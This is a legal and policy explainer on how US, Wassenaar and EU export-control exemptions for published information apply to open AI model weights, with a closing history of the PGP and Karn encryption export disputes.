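# Export-control exemptions for published information and the legal status of open AI model weights

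## Model weights, export controls and the question of publication

Export controls are laws that require a government licence to send certain sensitive goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Governments use them to keep weapons, and civilian products with military uses, away from rival states, embargoed countries and terrorist groups. Most regimes exempt information that is already public, on the reasoning that a licence requirement cannot keep foreign readers from information they can find in a library. In the 2020s this exemption became relevant to AI models that developers put online as files for anyone to download, which its drafters did not have in mind. Whether export law covers those files depends largely on whether they count as published information.

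### Weights, and what it means to release them

A current AI model consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers. The numbers start out random. During training, a computer repeatedly runs text, images or code through the program, measures how far its output is from the right one, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. The final numbers are the model's weights. They contain nearly everything the model has learned, though a person can learn almost nothing by reading them. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, describes weights as the billions of numbers that allow anyone with enough computing power to run their own copy of a model. They are also easy to carry. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

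The leading US laboratories have mostly kept their weights private. Vagle (2026) explains in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that each model stays on the company's machines and that customers pay to reach it through an application programming interface (API). The company runs each request itself and returns only the answer, so it can refuse a request, filter an answer, close an account or switch the model off for everyone.

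A developer that releases a model's weights gives users the model file itself. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that anyone with the necessary computing power can then use the model however they like, including for cyberattacks. Users can also modify it. Some open models need specialised hardware, while others run on a personal device, according to Hedlin (2026) in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. "Open weights" is a narrower term than "open source", because a developer may release the weights but keep the training data and training code private. Even competitors acknowledge the benefits of open models. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which sells hosted access to its models. In *Our position on open-weights models* (2026), a response to accusations that Anthropic wanted a ban, he calls open models without dangerous capabilities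 a public good that costs nothing beyond the computing power to run it.

A developer cannot take back an open release, because every download is a complete working copy that its owner can copy again, move to a machine with no internet connection or upload under another name. The developer of a hosted model can patch a newly discovered flaw or take the model offline, but a flaw in an open model remains on every machine whose owner does not update it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that users can also get round built-in safeguards by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on examples of their own choosing, or by jailbreaking, which means finding prompts that get past its refusals. Khawam (2026) concludes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that because developers lose control at publication, export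 controls work only if they apply at the right chokepoints.

How much this matters depends on how good the open models are. Hedlin reports that most of the capable ones were Chinese in September 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute had estimated that July that the leading open models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities.

### How an export control works

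An export control system has a list of controlled items, a definition of export, licensing decisions, and penalties. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the main US system for civilian and dual-use items, have all four. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers them.

The Commerce Control List describes goods, software and technology, often by exact technical parameters, and gives each entry a classification number. "Technology" here means the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 730* explains that the typical entry is "dual-use", with civil applications as well as military, terrorist or mass-destruction ones. Under the Bureau's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), nearly everything in the United States or of US origin is "subject to the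 EAR" unless an exclusion applies. Unlisted items are labelled EAR99 and can still need a licence, depending on where they are going or who will receive them. An exclusion removes an item from the EAR altogether, so the exclusion for published information matters even for models that appear on no list.

The definition of export covers any shipment or transmission out of the country "in any manner", so emailing a file abroad is an export. Part 730's examples include the electronic transmission of "non-public data that will be received abroad", where the word "non-public" already reflects the exemption for published information.

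An export can also happen without anything crossing a border. If a person in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person who is also in the country, the law treats the release as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. Showing someone a screen or having a conversation can be enough if it reveals controlled information. An engineer in Ohio who walks a visiting French researcher through controlled source code has exported it to France. The rule does not cover releases to US citizens, permanent residents or "protected individuals" (a category that includes refugees and people with asylum), according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports*. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports* gives the rationale that a job in a laboratory offers a good route to sensitive technical knowledge.

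These definitions fit AI models awkwardly. The deemed-export rule covers technology and source code but not object code, the machine-readable form of a program. A weights file does not obviously belong in any of the three, since no programmer wrote it and reading it does not teach anyone how to build anything. Rozenshtein regards the weights as the cleanest fit for export authority, but when a customer abroad queries a hosted model, the weights never leave the company's servers. A control on the weights alone would therefore cover the company's own foreign staff but not ordinary users abroad. Rozenshtein considers it far from clear that remote use of a model is an export at all. Export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners using US software over the internet, and in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would extend them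 to remote access. An open release does not raise this question, because the file itself ends up on foreign machines.

A licence is the agency's permission for a particular export, and only a small share of exports subject to the EAR need one. Whether an export needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, its recipient and its intended use, and standing licence exceptions cover many of the exports that would otherwise need one. Virtually all exports to an embargoed destination such as Cuba, however, require a licence. The Commerce Department can also impose a licence requirement immediately, without public rulemaking, by sending a company an "is informed" letter. It probably used such a letter against two of Anthropic's hosted models in June 2026.

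According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties*, a criminal violation of the EAR can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The civil maximum, as of January 2025, was $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A file that a developer gives away has no obvious transaction value to double, so the maximum would probably be the fixed sum for each violation the government chose to count. The agency can also deny a company its export privileges, which may hurt a firm with foreign customers more than any fine. The agency's *FY2025 BIS Annual Report* puts civil and criminal penalties for 2025 at about $324 million, up from about $16 million the year before. Of the 2025 total, $95 million came from a case against Cadence Design Systems, which had exported chip-design software and hardware to companies on a US restricted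 list.

### The second US system

Military items fall under a separate set of rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department administers through its Directorate of Defense Trade Controls. These rules have the same four parts, but their defaults are stricter. Their list, the US Munitions List, covers weapons and "technical data" about them. The eCFR's *Subpart B—General Policies and Processes*, the current text of the regulations, requires exporters to obtain approval before exporting any listed item unless a specific exemption applies. Anyone in the business of making or exporting such items must register with the Directorate, and making or exporting an item even once counts as being in the business.

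The ITAR definition of a deemed export is broader too. The EAR consider the foreign person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. Under the ITAR definition, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, a release counts as an export to every country where the person has ever held either. A release to an engineer who was born an Iranian citizen and is now a Canadian one is therefore an export to Canada under the Commerce Department's rules, but to both Canada and Iran under the State Department's. Civil fines are also higher under the ITAR, at up to $1.2 million per violation according to the Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*.

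The ITAR differs most from an ordinary licensing scheme in the discretion it gives officials. The State Department may refuse a licence when it thinks refusal would further world peace, national security or foreign policy, "or is otherwise advisable". The regulations also place these decisions outside the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute under which people in the United States normally ask a court to review agency decisions. Few people would object to this discretion over a shipment of missile parts, but over a document or a piece of software it lets officials decide what someone may publish.

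### When a licence meets free speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from abridging the freedom of speech, and a developer who wants to publish a file may try to invoke it. The outcome depends largely on how courts answer several questions.

One legal question is whether the government acts before or after the speech. A prior restraint is a rule or order that stops speech before it happens, for instance by requiring a licence to publish. American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional and put a heavy burden on the government to justify one. The reasoning is that a speaker punished afterward has already published and gets a trial, whereas a censor can suppress a text quietly and by delay. Where courts do tolerate licensing of expression, they generally want clear standards, short deadlines and quick access to a judge. An export licence for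 information resembles a prior restraint, since someone must ask an official and wait. A standard like "otherwise advisable" is close to the opposite of what courts look for. But the doctrine protects only speech, so it doesn't help someone seeking a licence to export equipment such as a centrifuge.

The level of scrutiny also depends on why the government is regulating. If a law targets speech because of what it says, courts normally apply strict scrutiny, and the government must prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest and that no less restrictive means is available. Most laws fail this test. If a law has some other aim and restricts speech only as a side effect, courts apply intermediate scrutiny, which many laws survive. The government must then show that the law serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression and doesn't burden speech substantially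 more than that interest requires. For example, a city's ban on loudspeakers after ten at night would face intermediate scrutiny, while a ban on loudspeakers criticising the mayor would face strict scrutiny. If a court finds that no speech is involved, the government needs little more than a rational reason for the law.

Software is hard to fit into this scheme because it has both a message and a function. A player piano roll has both too, because its holes record a tune that a trained eye can more or less read, and they also work the keys. A law banning certain rolls could target the message, if it covered rolls of a particular anthem, or the function, if it covered rolls that jam the mechanism. Source code is similar, since programmers read it and computers run it. Model weights are much closer to pure function, because computers run them and people can barely read them. But researchers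 do study weights and exchange them to communicate results, and a language model's output is mostly text. Vagle considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any regime licensing them should include First Amendment protections regardless.

### An exemption for libraries and a file that works

The exemption for published information was designed for journals, libraries and conferences, and its US text now also covers posting on public websites. The reasoning behind it is sound for those older forms of publication. Readers of an article on reactor physics still need materials, equipment and skilled people to use what they learn, so export law can exempt the article and control the equipment. Open weights remove much of this barrier because the published file is the model itself, and anyone who downloads it and has the computers to run it has a working system. Computing hardware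 is the only control point left, and anyone who can rent a server has access to some of it.

The exemption also treats public release more leniently than private sharing. If a model's weights need an export licence, a developer who emails them without one to a colleague in a restricted country commits a violation. But posting the same weights for the whole world, including that country, counts as publication, and the EAR does not cover published software and technology. This makes sense for a scientific paper, because the exemption exists to protect openness and secrecy is the warning sign. It is an odd result for a file that could help someone attack a power grid.

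If a government narrowed the exemption for weights on its own, it would hold back its own developers while foreign ones went on publishing. Most of the capable open models come from China, so a purely American rule would leave most of the supply untouched. The standard answer to this problem in export control is for supplier states to coordinate their lists, which they already do through bodies such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group (for chemical and biological weapons) and the Missile Technology Control Regime. Much of the detail in the American list derives from lists that several countries adopted together (Part 730). Those bodies control things that states broadly agree to keep scarce, whereas states disagree about the value of open models and compete to build them. *Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, 2026) asks what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether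 anyone could implement it. For export law, the question is whether these states could jointly decide that a file stops being publishable information above some level of capability.

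## How export regimes exempt published information

A civilian AI model that is subject to US export law will normally come under the EAR, so the Commerce Department's exemption matters most for open weights. The exemption is in Part 734, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. Some of its language is dated, as in Section 734.3(b)(2), which excludes printed matter, including sheet music, "children's picture and painting books" and phonograph records that reproduce the contents of books.

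The relevant provision for files is the next paragraph, § 734.3(b)(3), which removes published information and software from the EAR. It also removes the results of fundamental research, material taught in a university's catalogue courses, the contents of patents and open patent applications, non-proprietary descriptions of systems, and some telemetry data. A note adds that information outside the EAR's definition of "technology" is not subject to the EAR. The note matters for model weights because they fit the EAR's categories badly. Publication takes weights out of the EAR if they are technology or software, and if they are some other kind of information, they are not subject to it even before publication.

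### What counts as publishing

Under § 734.7, unclassified technology or software is "published" once members of the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The section gives examples:

- subscriptions open to anyone who wants to buy one
- libraries open to the public
- unlimited distribution at a conference or trade show that the interested public can attend
- unlimited distribution in any other form, including posting on a public website
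- submission of a manuscript, dataset or similar work for publication

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2015), which proposed the present wording, explains that these are only examples. For a developer of open weights, posting on a public website is enough, even though few of the people who can download a very large model own the hardware to run it.

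"Unclassified" excludes only information formally classified for national security under an executive order. That order covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls, so weights that a private company trained with its own money are normally unclassified, however dangerous the model may be.

The phrase "without restrictions upon its further dissemination" is harder to interpret. The final version of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), specifies that neither copyright nor ordinary ownership of the physical copy counts as a restriction. A price does not count either, since the examples include purchased subscriptions, but a confidentiality agreement plainly does. The licences of many open models fall between these cases. Some forbid particular uses, and some require very large companies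 to ask for permission. A ban on using a model for surveillance probably leaves the model published, because it does not stop anyone from passing the file on. A developer that gives the file only to approved researchers, on condition that they keep it to themselves, has not published it.

In February 2023 Meta released its first LLaMA model in roughly that way, and within about a week someone had posted the weights publicly. A commenter on the Bureau's 2015 proposal had already pointed out that the definition did not address information posted by someone other than its rightful owner. The Bureau agreed, and replied that other laws deal with such cases. Those laws may punish the person who leaked the weights, but the status of the weights is less clear. They probably count as published, because the definition depends on whether the public can get the material and does not mention who released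 it.

The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic, suggests that § 734.7 gives the company "a plausible out" because the section exempts widely disseminated software. This argument looks weak because the public cannot obtain the weights of a hosted model.

Under the rule on submissions, material that is not yet public counts as published when its author sends it to co-authors, editors, reviewers, conference organisers or researchers doing fundamental research, provided the author intends it to become public if accepted. The rule covers datasets, algorithms and "some other representation of knowledge", which could well include weights. If it does, an American laboratory could send an unreleased model to a co-author in Beijing without a licence, as long as the laboratory intended to publish it. A later rejection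 by the journal would not make the earlier transfer a violation, because the rule depends on the author's intention.

Certain encryption software, and files ready to feed into a machine that makes a firearm, stay under control even when published. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Published*, which gives the text as of August 2026, records three amendments since the Bureau rewrote the definition in June 2016. It contains no such exception for AI models.

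### Results on their way to publication

Section 734.8 also excludes technology and software that arise from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. Fundamental research means research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which the researchers have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions. Research takes months or years to reach a journal, and foreign students and colleagues see it before then. Without this exclusion, a professor might need a deemed-export licence to discuss an unfinished result with a foreign graduate student.

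The exclusion covers the results of research but not everything that goes into it. If a sponsor gives controlled software to a university, that software stays controlled. The sponsor may review a paper to make sure it does not reveal the sponsor's own secrets, and may delay it briefly to protect a patent. But once a researcher or company decides to keep a result proprietary, the result becomes subject to the EAR. It can qualify for the exclusion again if the restrictions on publishing it later end.

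Since 2016 these rules have applied equally to companies and universities. A company training a model that it has firmly decided to release could argue that the weights are outside the EAR even before release, and that its foreign employees can therefore work on them without a licence. A company that trains a model first and decides afterwards whether to release it has a much weaker argument, because its researchers are not yet free to publish. The same problem arises if a company reserves the right to withhold a model that fails safety tests, because a company's own safety review is not among those that § 734.8 expressly permits. Developers can partly avoid this problem by voluntarily submitting to prepublication review by the US government, since their research still counts as intended for publication if they release it in line with the outcome of the review.

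The Bureau first proposed to exempt only "technology" arising from fundamental research. Thirty-two commenters objected, and some argued that scientists may write their findings in a computer language as well as a natural one. The Bureau agreed and added software to the exemption. It refused a request from two other commenters to exempt physical goods (commodities), because the policy reasons for the exclusion "apply only to technology and software". A laboratory can therefore publish the design of a new sensor freely but may still need a licence to ship the sensor.

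### The State Department's definition

The ITAR, which cover military items, call exempt information "public domain". The University of Nevada, Reno's *Publicly available, public domain, and open source* warns researchers that the term means something else in copyright law, where it describes works that nobody owns. A new textbook, for example, is in the public domain for export purposes even though it is under full copyright.

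The exemption depends on the definitions of "technical data" and "public domain". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical data* defines the first as information needed to design, make, operate or repair a defence article, together with software directly related to one, and excludes information in the public domain. An ordinary chatbot is not on the US Munitions List, but a model built to guide a missile could be technical data under this definition.

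The Code of Federal Regulations' *Public domain* defines exempt information as information that is published and generally accessible to the public through newsstands and bookstores, subscriptions, second-class mail, public libraries, patents, open conferences "in the United States", fundamental research, or public release after approval by the responsible government agency. The list does not include websites. It also limits fundamental research to work at accredited institutions of higher learning in the United States, so a company laboratory cannot use that exemption. Older documents cite the definition as § 120.11, but it has been § 120.34 since the State Department gathered its definitions into one subpart, as the Federal Register's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2022) sets out.

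### Whether an author must ask first

Suppose an engineer in Texas has written up controlled but unclassified technology. She would need a licence to email the file to a company in Shanghai. May she instead put it on a public website, and so free it from control?

The Commerce Department does not treat publishing technology as an unlicensed export, although the wording of the EAR leaves some doubt. The EAR exempts technology that "has been made available", which could mean that a file is still controlled at the moment someone uploads it. The upload would then be an unlicensed export, even if the file became exempt a second later. In a set of official questions and answers, published in *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*, the Department told a researcher that no licence was necessary because "the planned publication" would make the results public. The Bureau of Industry and Security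 removed the questions and answers from the regulations in 2016, on the ground that such guidance belongs on its website.

The Bureau confirmed its reading in the same year. One commenter had observed that, under the proposed definition, publishing controlled technology would end the control. Another called internet posting a "loophole" because the website might be obscure and the file available only briefly, and a third warned of intentional abuse. The Bureau answered that published technology and software are not subject to the EAR. The engineer may therefore publish without asking permission, unless she has signed a confidentiality agreement or another law prevents it.

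The State Department takes the opposite view of military information. Its proposed rule, *International Traffic in Arms* (2015), stated expressly that authors must get approval before releasing technical data to the public. Approval could come from the State Department, the Defense Department's security review office, a government contracting authority, or another official authorised to give it. The State Department described the requirement as "not new". Under the proposal, data released without approval would remain technical data, and anyone who knowingly passed it on would violate the ITAR. If the government notified someone that the original release was unauthorised, sharing the data after that would be an offence.

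The argument for this position starts from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Licenses for the Export of Technical Data and Classified Defense Articles*, which requires a licence to disclose technical data to a foreign person by any means, unless an exemption applies. Posting data on a public website discloses it to foreign readers, and data that was not already public is still technical data when the author posts it. The same rules exempt data that a responsible agency has approved for unlimited distribution, even for export to embargoed countries, where most other exemptions do not apply. This suggests that the drafters expected authors to get approval.

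The list of publication routes suggests that not every author needs government approval. It mentions approval only for public release in other forms, and not for bookstores, libraries or conferences, which would make little sense if every author needed it. But the State Department can reply that the other entries describe places where the public finds information that someone has already released lawfully. Both readings are possible, and an author who chooses the wrong one risks criminal penalties.

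The Commerce Department received 30 comments against the State Department's proposed approval requirement, even though Commerce's own proposed rule contained no such provision. In the Federal Register's *International Traffic in Arms* (2016), the State Department completed some of its new definitions and left the rest to later rules. JD Supra, a legal news service, reported at the time that the unfinished items included "public domain" and the internet publication of technical data. In the February 2026 text of the regulations, the paragraph proposed for the approval requirement is still marked "Reserved", so the requirement remains the State Department's interpretation of its older rules.

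The Justice Department had doubted for decades that such a requirement could be constitutional. Its Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, examined the ITAR in 1978 at the request of the president's science adviser. Its opinion, *Constitutionality Under the First Amendment of ITAR Restrictions on Public Cryptography*, concluded that requiring a licence to publish cryptographic ideas was an unconstitutional prior restraint because the scheme lacked meaningful safeguards. The opinion concerned work by private scientists without government supervision or support.

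Three years later the State Department asked the office about a narrower draft of its rules. The office still found constitutional problems and, in the Justice Department's *Memorandum Opinion for the Office of Munitions Control, Department of State* (1981), advised the State Department to narrow the rules itself before a court did. According to the opinion's official summary, *Constitutionality of the Proposed Revision of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations*, the government could require a licence from an exporter that had arranged to help a foreign enterprise acquire or use technology. The opinion treated ordinary scientific communication differently. *Plaintiff's Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (Cohn, Tien and colleagues, 1996), a brief for a mathematician who wanted to publish encryption code, quotes the opinion's warning that the rules could reach unclassified remarks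 by "a technical lecturer at a university". A 1984 Justice Department memorandum on a further draft restated the 1978 conclusion.

The office was just as critical of a draft of the Commerce Department's rules in July 1981. The Justice Department's *Constitutionality of Proposed Revisions of the Export Administration Regulations* found that the draft required a licence for a wide range of protected speech and that a court would quite likely strike it down as too broad. It added that penalties after publication could constitutionally cover far more conduct than a licensing scheme could. These opinions are legal advice that does not bind courts, and the office was thinking of papers and lectures rather than working software. But they may help explain why the Commerce Department lets authors publish without asking permission, and they give a future government that wants to restrict weights a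 reason to prefer penalties to licensing.

### Wassenaar and the other international lists

Other countries use almost the same exemption because they draw on the same international lists. The broadest list comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that has coordinated export controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods since 1996. Its members are the United States, Canada, Mexico, Argentina, every EU country except Cyprus, the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine, Turkey, Russia, India, Japan, South Korea, Australia, New Zealand and South Africa. China is not a member but has its own exclusion for public technology.

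Two notes at the front of Wassenaar's dual-use list contain the exemption. The General Technology Note exempts technology "in the public domain", basic scientific research and the minimum information necessary for a patent application. The General Software Note exempts software in the public domain, along with most software that shops sell to anyone without restriction and that users can install without much help from the supplier. Under the definition both notes use, technology or software is "in the public domain" if it is available without restrictions on its further dissemination, even if it is copyrighted. Open weights would qualify under either note, so it makes little difference here whether a weights file is technology or software.

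The Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Australia Group use nearly identical wording to exempt published information. The Bureau of Industry and Security described its own definition of "published" as substantially the same as theirs. A government that wanted to control published weights would therefore depart from a definition that most major exporters of advanced technology share.

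None of these arrangements is a treaty. Wassenaar's members make a political commitment to apply the agreed lists, and each decides for itself whether to grant a licence. They change the lists by consensus, so any single member, including Russia, can block an amendment. The lists have legal force only when a government writes them into its own law, which the Commerce Department does in the United States by issuing a rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* put the decisions of Wassenaar's December 2015 meeting into effect in September 2016 and amended ten parts of the regulations.

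The European Union exempts published information through Regulation 2021/821, which applies directly in every member state. Annex I to the regulation combines the lists of the four groups and reproduces their notes, so the public-domain exemption is binding law across the EU. The European Commission updates the annex when the groups change their lists. The notes also exempt "basic scientific research", which is narrower than the American idea of fundamental research because it excludes work aimed mainly at a practical goal. Training a commercial AI model would be hard to fit into this category.

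Wassenaar's definition covers material that someone "has made available" but does not settle whether the first person to publish it needs permission. A government can therefore take either the Commerce or the State Department's approach and still claim to follow the text. The stricter reading, that permission is needed, is easier to defend under the EU regulation, which defines export to include making software or technology available electronically to people outside the EU. On that reading, a researcher in Rotterdam who uploads controlled technology for the first time has exported it before the exemption can apply.

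Another limit of the EU exemption is that Article 4 of the regulation does not repeat it. The exemption is in the notes to the control list, while Article 4 lets authorities require a licence for unlisted items that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. A European government that wanted to stop a release of unlisted weights might try Article 4 first, but it would have to connect the release to one of those uses, which is difficult when anyone can obtain the weights.

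### Informational materials in sanctions law

US sanctions, like export controls, can stop a transfer abroad. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the president can declare a national emergency and prohibit dealings with a foreign country or its citizens. The Treasury Department runs most of the resulting sanctions. Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview* warns its staff that sending even public information to a sanctioned country may require a licence.

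The Berman Amendment of 1988 bars the president from using IEEPA to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information or informational materials. The statute's examples include publications, films, photographs and artworks, and in 1994 Congress extended the protection to any format or medium of transmission. The Treasury Department reads the amendment as protecting works that already exist, so an American publisher may sell a finished book to Iran but may need permission to commission one there. The amendment also allows some controls that serve national security, non-proliferation or counter-terrorism.

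Courts have applied the exemption for informational materials to digital services. In 2020 federal judges in Washington and Pennsylvania blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok, partly because its users' videos were informational materials. Whether model weights also qualify is an open question. Legion Legaltech raised a similar argument about Anthropic's models when it sued over the Commerce Department's letter in June 2026, according to the Harvard Law Review essay. The argument is stronger for open weights because they are finished files that anyone can copy. The Treasury Department's Iran regulations deny the exemption to software subject to the EAR, but published software is not subject to the EAR, so publication removes that obstacle.

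The Berman Amendment does not limit the Commerce Department's export controls, which now rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. As the Harvard essay points out, that statute contains no equivalent protection. The exemption for published information is a regulation that the Commerce Department wrote and can amend. Section 734.1 specifies that Part 734 describes how far the government has used its legal authority, not the limits of that authority. An administration could remove model weights from the exemption without new legislation, though it would still have to defend the change under the First Amendment.

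| Regime | Legal force | What is exempt | Approval before first publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAR (US, dual-use) | Regulation | Published technology and software; results of fundamental research | Not necessary |
| ITAR (US, military) | Regulation | Information in the public domain; fundamental research at US universities | Necessary, according to the State Department |
| Wassenaar and the three other supplier groups | Political commitment | Technology and software in the public domain | Left to each state |
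| EU Regulation 2021/821 | Directly binding law | The same, for listed items | Not settled by the text |
| US sanctions under IEEPA | Statute (Berman Amendment) | Information and informational materials | Not necessary for existing works |

### The reasons for the exemption

Governments and scholars usually defend the exemption by appealing to free speech, the needs of science and the futility of controlling information that is already public, but these reasons support different rules.

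Free speech matters most as a rationale for the exemption in the United States. The Harvard essay treats both § 734.7 and the Berman Amendment as expressions of First Amendment values, and the Justice Department's opinions support this. But free speech cannot fully explain the exemption, because governments with very different speech laws, including Russia's, accepted it too. The rationale also applies to a file only if the file is speech, and it is uncertain whether model weights are.

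The Reagan administration set out the scientific argument for the exemption in National Security Decision Directive 189, issued in 1985. The present rules draw on the directive's definition of fundamental research. Under the directive, the government would leave the results of such research unrestricted as far as possible and use classification where it needed secrecy. The administration reasoned that American science gained more from open exchange than the Soviet Union gained from reading American journals. Open weights bring some of the same benefits, since outside researchers can examine a model's internals and repeat each other's experiments without asking the developer.

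However, the argument is stronger for findings than for products. The Commerce Department made this distinction when it refused to exempt physical goods produced by fundamental research. A biologist can publish a study of a virus without mailing samples to every reader. Weights take the form of software, which puts them on the exempt side, but releasing them is in some ways closer to sending out the samples. Scientists could instead study the most dangerous models under supervised access, but the developer or the government would then have a say in who does the research.

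Of the reasons for exempting published information, futility is the easiest to accept but justifies the narrowest exemption. If thousands of people have already downloaded a model, requiring a licence to email it to one more person achieves almost nothing and mostly burdens people who obey the law. This justifies exempting copies that are already public, but not letting a developer publish controlled material, because before release the weights are on a few servers and a control can still work. A rule based only on futility could require approval for the first release and exempt later copies. The Commerce Department's rule lets the developer publish without anyone's approval, so it has to be justified by arguments about free speech or science.

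## Encryption software as a munition: PGP and Karn

In the 1990s the US government required a licence to export encryption software, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Some of this software was already in bookshops or free on the internet, so the government had to decide whether the public-availability exemption covered a file that a computer could run.

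### Why encryption needed an arms licence

After the Second World War, nearly all buyers of encryption equipment were armies and governments, so the United States classed all cryptography as a munition. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) describes how this classification stopped making sense in the 1970s. IBM developed a cipher that became a federal standard in 1977, and academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first agreeing on a secret key. Banks and software companies came to need encryption for ordinary business, but it stayed on the US Munitions List. Officials tried to separate civilian from military systems by strength, which didn't work well because a system that can protect a billion-dollar bank transfer can also protect a top-secret message.

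The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had the most to lose. Its equipment had to select messages for recording within a fraction of a second, so even weak encryption would interfere if enough people used it. The agency had hoped that a committee of the American Council on Education would recommend legal limits on cryptographic research and publication, but the committee proposed only that authors voluntarily send their papers to the agency for comment. Export licensing gave the NSA much more influence. The State Department made the formal decisions, but Bruce Schneier told developers in *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition* that the NSA controlled cryptographic exports "in reality". He also reprinted the agency's claim that it approved over 90% of the cryptographic products the State Department referred to it. That figure leaves out products that companies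 weakened beforehand or never submitted.

A developer who wanted to send encryption software abroad had two options. One was a munitions licence, which covered a particular product and a named customer and could take months. Someone giving a program away online could not use one, because they could not name the recipients. The other was a "commodity jurisdiction" request, in which the developer asked the State Department to rule that the product belonged under the Commerce Department's milder controls. The developer sent the application to the State Department and the product to the NSA.

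In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security agreed on faster export approval for products using certain algorithms with keys of up to 40 bits. A personal computer of the time could break such a key in about a month. American computer companies typically made more than half their sales abroad and did not want to maintain two versions of each product, so the export limit also weakened the encryption they sold at home.

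### PGP

In June 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email. A bill before the Senate contained a non-binding resolution that makers of communications systems should let the government read users' messages. Zimmermann feared a binding law would follow and wanted the public to have strong encryption first. PGP's main cipher used 128-bit keys. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so trying every 128-bit key would take 2^88 (about 3 × 10^26) times as long as trying every 40-bit key.

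That same month someone posted PGP to Usenet, an internet discussion system, and it spread around the world. The Customs Service investigated Zimmermann for three years on suspicion of violating the ITAR. He maintained throughout that he had not put PGP on the internet, according to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996), and his lawyer said he "gave it to friends", according to The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped*. In a sworn 1996 statement, *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*, he recounts that Customs officers questioned him at Dulles airport in November 1994 and refused his requests for a lawyer.

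It was unclear whether anyone had committed an offence. The ITAR defined the export of a defence article as "sending or taking" it out of the country, and a person who posts a file on an American computer arguably does neither, even if foreigners then download it. No court ruled on the point, because the US attorney's office in San Jose closed the investigation in January 1996 without charging anyone or giving reasons. In *News Release* (1996), Zimmermann's lawyer, Philip Dubois, suggested that the government may have feared a ruling that posting was not an export, or that the controls were unconstitutional. He also warned that exporting encryption software was still illegal.

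In March 1995, while the investigation was still open, Zimmermann also published PGP's complete source code as a $55 book with MIT Press. Zimmermann (1995), in the *Author's preface to the book*, reasoned that the government would find it politically difficult to ban the export of a book that anyone could find in a library. In January, MIT Press had asked the State Department to confirm that the book was in the public domain. The publisher disclosed that the book contained all the code needed for a working PGP, in a typeface that scanners could read. The Department did not answer, even after a second letter gave it ten days. Zimmermann heard informally that the State Department, the Commerce Department and the NSA could not agree.

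The government therefore never cleared the PGP book, but it did not stop the book from leaving the country. In a 1995 message, *Reconstructing PGP 2.6.1 Sourcecode by Scanning and OCR'ing the MIT-Press Book*, a reader at the University of Bremen noted that the foreword warned the book might not be exportable and that international distributors seemed to ignore this. The reader asked whether German law allowed extracting the code and publishing it online.

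Diffie and Landau suggest that the book helps explain why the government dropped the case. That is possible, but the book appeared almost four years after the Usenet posting, and a right to export a book would not have made the earlier electronic release lawful. The State Department had already ruled differently on a book and a disk containing the same code.

### One text on paper and on disk

The first edition of Schneier's *Applied Cryptography* printed source code for several encryption algorithms. In February 1994 the engineer Philip Karn asked the State Department whether the book came under its export controls. Less than three weeks later the Department answered that it did not, because the book was in the public domain, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Legal Cases* archive. The answer did not cover the disks that Schneier offered separately. Karn then submitted his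 own disk of the book's code, and the Department ruled it a defence article. He appealed twice within the Department, lost both times and sued in September 1995.

Karn argued that if the printed code was in the public domain, the same code on a disk was too. The State Department replied that the public-domain exemption covered only technical data. The Munitions List specifically named encryption software, so the Department treated the disk as a defence article rather than technical data, regardless of how many people already had the code.

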